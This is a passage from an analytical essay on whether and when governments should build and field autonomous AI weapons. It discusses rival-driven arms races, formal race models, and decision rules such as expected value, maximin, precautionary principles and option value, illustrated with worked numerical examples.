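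A military may not need much data where there are few civilians to hit. Simpson and Müller give as examples air-to-air combat, space, underwater warfare and nearly uninhabited land. Ramos, who is much more sceptical, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean. But there can be civilians even in places that seem empty. Air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf when the Vincennes shot down an airliner there.

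Stuart Russell's warning that more frequent attacks could cancel out the gain from accuracy applies here too. The American paper argues instead that accurate weapons let an army fire fewer of them. Simpson and Müller's first condition compares the whole risk that each army's operations pose to civilians, so it covers extra attacks within a war but not extra wars. Simpson and Müller call the worry that such weapons make war too likely "serious" but don't try to answer it.

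Finally, some critics would reject AI weapons even if they were safer. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he still considers such targeting unethical. Better evidence about failures would not answer his objection, so it would support a permanent ban rather than a delay.

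### The argument from rivals

The other argument for building AI weapons depends on what enemies will do:

1. Rivals will build AI weapons whatever one's own country does.
2. A country without them would be easier to attack or defeat.
3. That danger is greater than the danger from the weapons themselves.
4. So the country should build them too.

A 2017 essay in TIME explains why treaties may not solve the problem. All countries may be better off without autonomous weapons, but each could lose a war if it kept to a treaty and a rival cheated. If the weapons were decisive, a treaty that disarmed only law-abiding countries would be the worst outcome. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such cheating can happen.

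Simpson and Müller counter that most countries gave up landmines despite similar fears. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2015, because five countries that fear Russia have since given notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty.

A better objection is that rivals partly respond to each other. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He meant to discourage an American build-up, but his boast helped to cause one. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

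This objection does not help Ukraine, which is already fighting an enemy with autonomous drones. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, presents the case that Ukraine needs battlefield AI. It quotes Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." The article also reports that cheap AI-assisted interceptor drones save costly air-defence missiles.

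Ukraine's need for these weapons gives it a reason to accept more risk, but does not make drones better at recognising soldiers. Despite that need, its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Hoskins calls such human control an illusion, because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. Still, Ukraine has reason to care about mistakes, since most of the fighting is on its own territory, where mistaken attacks kill its citizens.

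Countries at peace rely more on deterrence. An enemy may doubt that a government would risk thousands of soldiers to defend an ally, but find it easier to believe that it would send drones. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that autonomous weapons for this reason make threats more credible without a large mobilisation, but warns that they also create new ways for a conflict to escalate by accident. Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the weapons will function, so a country gains from testing them well and letting others see some of the results.

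### Models of technology races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how dangerous a race becomes when every competitor reasons this way. They designed the model for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but suggested that it could apply to other technologies.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

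Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

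If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two bitterly hostile teams (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, safety is 1, so there is no disaster. If there are five such teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

What the teams know about each other also matters. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| What the teams know | Very hostile, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Less hostile, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1) |
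|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, a leader cuts safety to stay ahead if a rival is close behind, but can be careful if its advantage is large. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the most risks. Learning about a rival can therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters.

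This model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If *k* is a country's score, the first of two countries wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

Here *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, but more than 99% if *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, this stops being true when *m* rises above about 6.

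Nobody can measure *m* for AI weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical cases such as the missile race, but they chose those cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are not a strong test of it. The war in Ukraine suggests that a small lead in drones is not decisive, since both sides keep adapting. If so, more openness about what each country's weapons can do would probably reduce the danger. This reasoning would not extend to an AI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces, because even a small lead there could be decisive.

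Rival countries might also avoid a race. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile. *The IAEA Solution* examines pacts in which the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading country shares other discoveries.

The race models fit some dangers of AI weapons better than others. They assume that making a weapon safer always makes it perform worse and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. But a drone that attacks its own side's trucks is both unsafe and ineffective, so an army has a selfish reason to fix it even in a race. It has less reason to fix a drone that kills foreign civilians or could easily spread to terrorists. Competition is therefore most likely to make governments neglect dangers that fall mainly on other people.

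### What the rival argument supports

The argument for building AI weapons is strongest for defences. A country whose enemy has drones that jamming can't stop needs some way to shoot them down, whatever it thinks of autonomous weapons in general. Software that aims at a drone over empty ground also puts fewer people at risk than software that searches a town for soldiers.

A country can research and test AI weapons without fielding them. If it never studies them, it will not know how an enemy's drones fail or how to deceive them. A country at peace could also keep a tested design, trained crews and a factory that could start production quickly, and wait to field the weapon until a rival did so or war seemed close. The main objection is that a weapon kept in reserve is not tested in battle, and its software soon becomes outdated. Regular trials against an opponent who tries to fool the weapon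 would reduce these problems but not remove them. Research also creates designs that spies can steal.

The argument gives much weaker support to fielding an unreliable weapon. A rival's progress does not improve one's own software, and even a defensive weapon can fail. In the last days of the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error made the system less precise the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it.

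A desperate army might reasonably field an unreliable weapon if its other options were worse. To show that they were, its commanders would have to compare the weapon with those options, such as fibre-optic drones, artillery or retreat. Showing that the enemy has a similar weapon would not be enough.

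## How to decide when the danger is uncertain

A government comparing an AI weapon with its alternatives will rarely have good estimates of how likely each is to cause harm. It still has to decide, and the main decision rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. None requires a full understanding of the danger, but they differ on how much danger a government may accept while the evidence is incomplete.

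### Expected value and worst cases

Suppose a new autonomous drone would bring a country benefits worth 10 a year for two years if its design is safe. If the design is unsafe, fielding the drone would cause an irreversible loss of 50, such as an unintended war. Engineers estimate an 80% chance that the design is safe.

Under the expected-value rule, a government multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. Building the drone now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6. Never building it is worth 0, so the government builds it.

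The government can use this rule without knowing the exact probability that the drone is unsafe. If that probability is *u*, building the drone is worth 20 − 70*u*, which is above zero when *u* is below about 29%. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even calculation when experts can give only a range. If the engineers say that *u* is between 10% and 25%, building is better than never building throughout the range. If the range is 10% to 40%, building could be worth anything from 13 to −8, so the calculation does not show which choice is better.

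Another rule, maximin, ignores probabilities. The government compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. The worst outcome of building is −50 and the worst outcome of not building is 0, so the government does not build. An article in Lawfare argues for applying maximin to AI in general, because a new technology may carry a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify.

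A government that followed maximin strictly would reject the drone even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. In *Maximin* (2020), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for most regulation, though he accepts that it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. The answer also depends on which disasters people list, so both sides can appeal to the worst case. If a country without the drone might lose a war at a cost of 60, that becomes the worst outcome, and the same rule favours building the drone.

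Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and the best outcome the government could have had in the same circumstances. If the drone is unsafe, building it brings a regret of 50. If it is safe, not building it brings a regret of 20. The government picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it doesn't build the drone. If a safe drone were worth 60 instead of 20, the government would build it.

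Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. People may do so because they cannot assign precise probabilities, or because they dislike risk even when they know the odds. Good test results should make a government less cautious if it was cautious only because it lacked precise probabilities, but a government that dislikes risk itself may still refuse a weapon whose failure rate it knows precisely.

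### Two careful versions of the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof of harm is not enough reason to go ahead. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version in 2006, building on work by John Rawls. He starts with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems sensible to choose the second.

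Gardiner recommends avoiding the worst case only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

- Nobody can say reliably how likely the outcomes are.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could end in a way they cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

The drone does not meet these conditions, because the engineers have an 80% estimate that they trust. If they withdrew the estimate, Gardiner's rule would forbid the drone only in a country that could easily do without its benefits. A country with friendly neighbours might be able to, but Ukraine could not.

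Sunstein objects that the rule is close to trivial, because anyone would avoid a possible catastrophe if doing so required giving up almost nothing. The philosopher Daniel Steel makes a similar criticism. The objection has some merit, but the rule's conditions do seem to fit a few AI weapons that most governments could easily do without, such as software that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Gardiner's rule gives governments a reason to forgo these weapons without waiting for an estimate of the danger.

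Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, proposes a more flexible version of the principle. It first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. People then fill in a conditional rule of the form "if there is this much evidence of this kind of harm, take this precaution." The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means that it is consistent (the same rule would not also condemn the precaution itself) and efficient (no less burdensome precaution would also be consistent).

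For the drone, a government might try the rule "if fielding a weapon could possibly cause a loss of 50, do not field it". The rule is consistent as long as going without the drone could not cause a comparable loss. If going without it might lead to an invasion that causes a loss of 60, the rule excludes both choices, so the government cannot use it. The government could then require stronger evidence, such as trial results or combat records, and see whether that evidence supports only one of the two dangers. Steel also applies the consistency test to preventive war. If every rule that would support invading Iraq in 2003 would also support not invading, the precautionary principle could not justify the invasion.

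The decision depends heavily on how people define the harm. A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague. One official might call a border clash that kills 50 people a catastrophe while another calls it an incident, so each could choose the definition that produces the answer they want. Defence ministries could limit this by setting thresholds for these terms before they consider a particular weapon.

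### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". A government that must avoid every possible serious harm can neither field a drone that might kill civilians nor leave it unused, because an enemy might then kill people the drone would have protected. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, extends the objection to homeland security and war.

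In his view, people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the dangers. They worry most about what comes easily to mind, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing an equal gain. This could bias people for or against AI weapons. Someone who has just read about the deaths in Zaporizhzhia may think only of rogue drones, while someone whose town is under bombardment may think only of the enemy.

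Defenders of the principle reply that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel adds historical evidence that delays in responding to early warnings about health and the environment often led to serious, lasting harm. Supposedly excessive precautions, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin, were mostly cheap and easy to reverse.

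That reply is weaker for weapons, because a country that loses a war for lack of a weapon may not be able to reverse its decision the way a government can remove a warning label. Steel's consistency test rejects any rule that condemns both choices, but this can leave a government with little guidance when both dangers are grave. It would then have to make rough comparisons. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the government would lose by avoiding it. Officials can sometimes answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

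### Option value

Besides building the drone now or never building it, a government can wait and decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and people may learn more before making it. For example, loggers who spare a forest this year can still cut it next year, but they can't undo the cutting if they learn later that it was a mistake.

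Suppose the government waits a year, learns whether the drone is safe, and builds it only if it is. The government gives up the first year's benefits but avoids the loss of 50. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 6 for building now.

All of that 8 comes from learning. If the government learned nothing during the year, building the drone for the one remaining year would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it would not build and would get 0. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, which here is 8. Economists also use "option value" for the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which here is only 2. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures are related. An advocate of delay who quoted 8 as the gain from waiting would be exaggerating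 it.

Delay also does harm, as the argument from rivals implies. Suppose that going without the drone for the first year exposes the country to attack, a loss of 3. Waiting is then worth 5, which is less than the value of building now. Never building also brings the loss of 3, because the country is just as exposed in the first year.

| Choice | Result if the drone is safe | Result if it is unsafe | Expected value | Largest regret |
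|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | −50 | 6 | 47 |
| Wait a year, then build only if safe | 7 | −3 | 5 | 13 |
| Never build | −3 | −3 | −3 | 23 |

Expected value now favours building at once, while minimax regret favours waiting. Under maximin, waiting and never building tie because the worst outcome of each is −3, but waiting does better if the drone turns out to be safe. Steel's version of the precautionary principle also favours waiting, because building now is the only option that could cause a loss of 50, and waiting sacrifices less than giving the drone up. Gardiner's rule does not apply while the engineers trust their estimate.

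A small change in the estimated risk can reverse the case for building now. If the chance that the drone is unsafe is 25% instead of 20%, building now is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 4.5. Nobody can estimate the chance that a new weapon will start a war anywhere near that precisely, so a government that relied on expected value alone could be basing its decision on a guess.

The case for waiting also has a weakness, because a year of study may not reveal whether the design is safe. Suppose the study detects an unsafe design with probability *q*, and the government builds the drone unless the study finds a problem. Ignoring any losses from delay, waiting is then worth 8 − 10(1 − *q*), which exceeds 6 only if *q* is above 80%. In this example, tests that miss a quarter of unsafe designs would not justify the delay.

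Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Economists have made this point about climate change, since greenhouse gases released during a delay stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Similarly, an army that loses territory while it studies a drone may never regain that territory.

### When only prototypes can reveal the danger

People can learn some facts about a weapon only by building one. If the government needs a prototype to learn whether the drone is safe, doing nothing for a year is worth 0, even if the delay does no harm, while building the drone now is worth 6. A ban on all development would therefore remove the main reason for waiting, because it would rule out the prototype.

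Building prototypes during the first year and fielding the drone only if they prove safe does better than either. If the prototypes cost 1, this is worth 8 − 1 = 7. But prototypes also create designs that others can steal. A 10% chance of a theft that does harm worth 10 would lower the value by another 1, to 6, the same as building at once. Someone who supports waiting for this reason should therefore support research, testing and strict security.

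Even good prototypes say little about misuse, or about whether cheap drones will lead governments to start more wars.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The sociologist David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can control a technology early on, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him.

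The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why both halves of the dilemma arise. New technologies are still changing, and many of their effects appear only once people use them widely and adjust their lives to them. By then, groups with a stake in the technology have formed, and they resist controls. For AI weapons, these would include manufacturers with large contracts, officers whose careers depend on drone units, and allies who have bought the weapons. An army that has replaced its artillery with drones would also find it harder to give the drones up.

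The dilemma weakens the argument for waiting because it suggests that people learn little about large-scale effects just by waiting. But it also makes a promise to field a weapon now and withdraw it if problems appear less credible.

One answer is to keep early decisions small. Suppose the government fields a tenth of the planned drones in the first year, with a tenth of the benefit or loss, then learns whether the design is safe and fields the full fleet only if it is. This plan is worth 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 5 = 7.8, which is much better than fielding them all at once and almost as good as waiting would be if the delay did no harm. But fielding 100 drones may not show how 1,000 would react to an enemy fleet.

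Governments can also make it easier to stop using an AI weapon. They could let permission to use it expire after a year unless officials renew it, or keep enough artillery for the army to manage without AI drones. Both would cost money, and a wartime government might renew every permission automatically.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is scarce, the outcome often depends on who has to supply it. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 proposed that anyone who wants to carry out a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. A reasonable version of this rule requires proof to a set standard. Critics sometimes take it to require proof of absolute safety, which would stop nearly everything.

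Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the danger. Builders have a reason to run tests if they must first show that a weapon meets a standard, but they have a reason not to look for problems if they may go ahead until someone shows that it is dangerous.

Zając (2024), who opposes a general ban, proposes dividing the burden of proof. Builders should prove that their weapons comply with the law of war, and supporters of a ban should prove their other objections. He suspects that many machine-learning designs will fail realistic tests, and warns that manufacturers and armies may then press for lower requirements. He places the rest of the burden on supporters of a ban because governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a useful weapon means asking them to take a serious risk.

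Zając is right that restraint can put people in danger, but his division puts part of the burden of proof on people who cannot get the evidence, because armies keep their failure rates, export records and lost designs secret. Some legal scholars suggest instead that critics should have to offer some evidence of a serious danger, and builders should then have to supply information about it. That would suit weapons better, provided that independent reviewers could see the classified records.

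The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises ordinary cost–benefit analysis for adding up gains and losses without regard to how they are distributed or whether the people at risk accepted it. Enemy civilians have not agreed to the risk from AI weapons, and most of the benefit goes to the side that fields the weapons.

A government could respond by giving more weight to harm to people who had no say. If it counts the drone's possible loss twice, building now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. Building now is then better than never building only if the chance that the drone is unsafe is below about 17%, instead of 29%. Doubling the loss is arbitrary, but it is also arbitrary to give imposed risks the same weight as chosen ones.

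Requiring actual consent would go too far. No army can get consent from enemy civilians before it fires artillery, so a country that had to get it could not defend itself. Lack of consent is better treated as a reason to demand stronger evidence, and to compare a weapon with the safest alternative instead of the one the army already uses.

### The rules at each stage

The rules' recommendations are more alike for early stages than for late ones. The table lists them, assuming that nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes.

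| Stage | Expected value | Maximin | Gardiner's version | Steel's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Usually go ahead | Depends on the disasters considered | Usually does not apply | Go ahead and protect the designs |
| Testing on a closed range | Go ahead | Usually go ahead | Usually does not apply | Go ahead with safety barriers |
| Narrow defensive fielding | Go ahead if attacks are likely | May forbid it | Does not apply if lives depend on it | Go ahead within strict limits |
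| Weapons that hunt people over wide areas | Depends on guesses | Forbid, unless going without is worse | Forbid where there is little to gain | Forbid, or find a narrower alternative |

Research harms few people directly, and its main danger is that designs will spread. Steel's efficiency test favours guarding the designs over stopping the work, because guarding them would do less harm than going without the knowledge. But even Gardiner's narrow rule could justify stopping a project to build the shipping container of tiny drones that Stuart Russell described, because an army would gain little from it and nobody could recall the design once it leaked.

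Testing offers the most information for the least irreversible harm, as long as the test range is empty and the drones cannot fly far beyond it. The Pentagon's plan for "continuous field experimentation" does not have this advantage if the experiments take place in combat. Civilians nearby face the same danger whether officials call an experiment testing or fielding, so a combat experiment should meet the standard for fielding.

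Strict maximin, which judges each option only by its worst outcome, can be unreasonable when applied to narrow defensive weapons. Suppose an automatic gun protects a base from incoming drones. Without the gun, attacks kill an average of ten soldiers a month. With it, they kill an average of two, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each month that the gun shoots down an aircraft carrying 150 people. The gun therefore reduces expected deaths from 10 a month to 2.15. Yet the worst outcome is worse with the gun, because the base could still fall and the gun could also hit the aircraft. A government following strict maximin would reject the gun and leave its soldiers undefended.

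Steel's version leads to the more sensible question of how to make the accident less likely without giving up much. The army could keep the gun away from air routes and require an operator to switch it on. Zając goes beyond defence and considers uncrewed fighters that attack only enemy aircraft inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. He argues that they would not break the law of war there, since an aircrew can leave the fight only by bailing out. His argument depends on civilian aircraft actually staying out, and the Vincennes shot down an airliner where fighting and civilian flights overlapped.

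Weapons that search wide areas for people to attack have the worst combination of features. Tests cover few of the situations they may encounter, their mistakes kill people who did not accept the risk, and the same software would be useful in a massacre or a coup. In a draft resolution, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) said that the legal duty to take precautions in attack requires users to be able to adjust or cancel an autonomous weapon's effects if necessary. A drone that hunts people for hours without a radio link could not meet that requirement.

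For a country at peace, every rule except expected value gives a fairly clear reason not to field such weapons. Expected value could support them only if officials trusted a low estimate of dangers that nobody has measured. The choice is less clear for a country facing invasion. Gardiner's rule no longer applies, because the country cares a great deal about what it might gain. Under maximin, the answer depends on whether defeat would be worse than anything the weapon could do. Steel's consistency test rules out a simple prohibition if thousands of people could also die without the weapon.

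Even then, the country would have to compare the weapon with narrower ones. Suppose drones that attack only armoured vehicles, in a marked area and for one hour, would provide 80% of the military benefit with a tenth of the danger to civilians. The remaining fifth of the wide-area weapon's benefit would then have to outweigh nine-tenths of its danger. In the earlier example, where a safe drone was worth 20 and an unsafe one −50, choosing the wide-area weapon over the narrower one would be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 45 = −5.8. The country could reject the wide-area weapon on expected value alone, even though it would look worth building if the only alternative were to build nothing.
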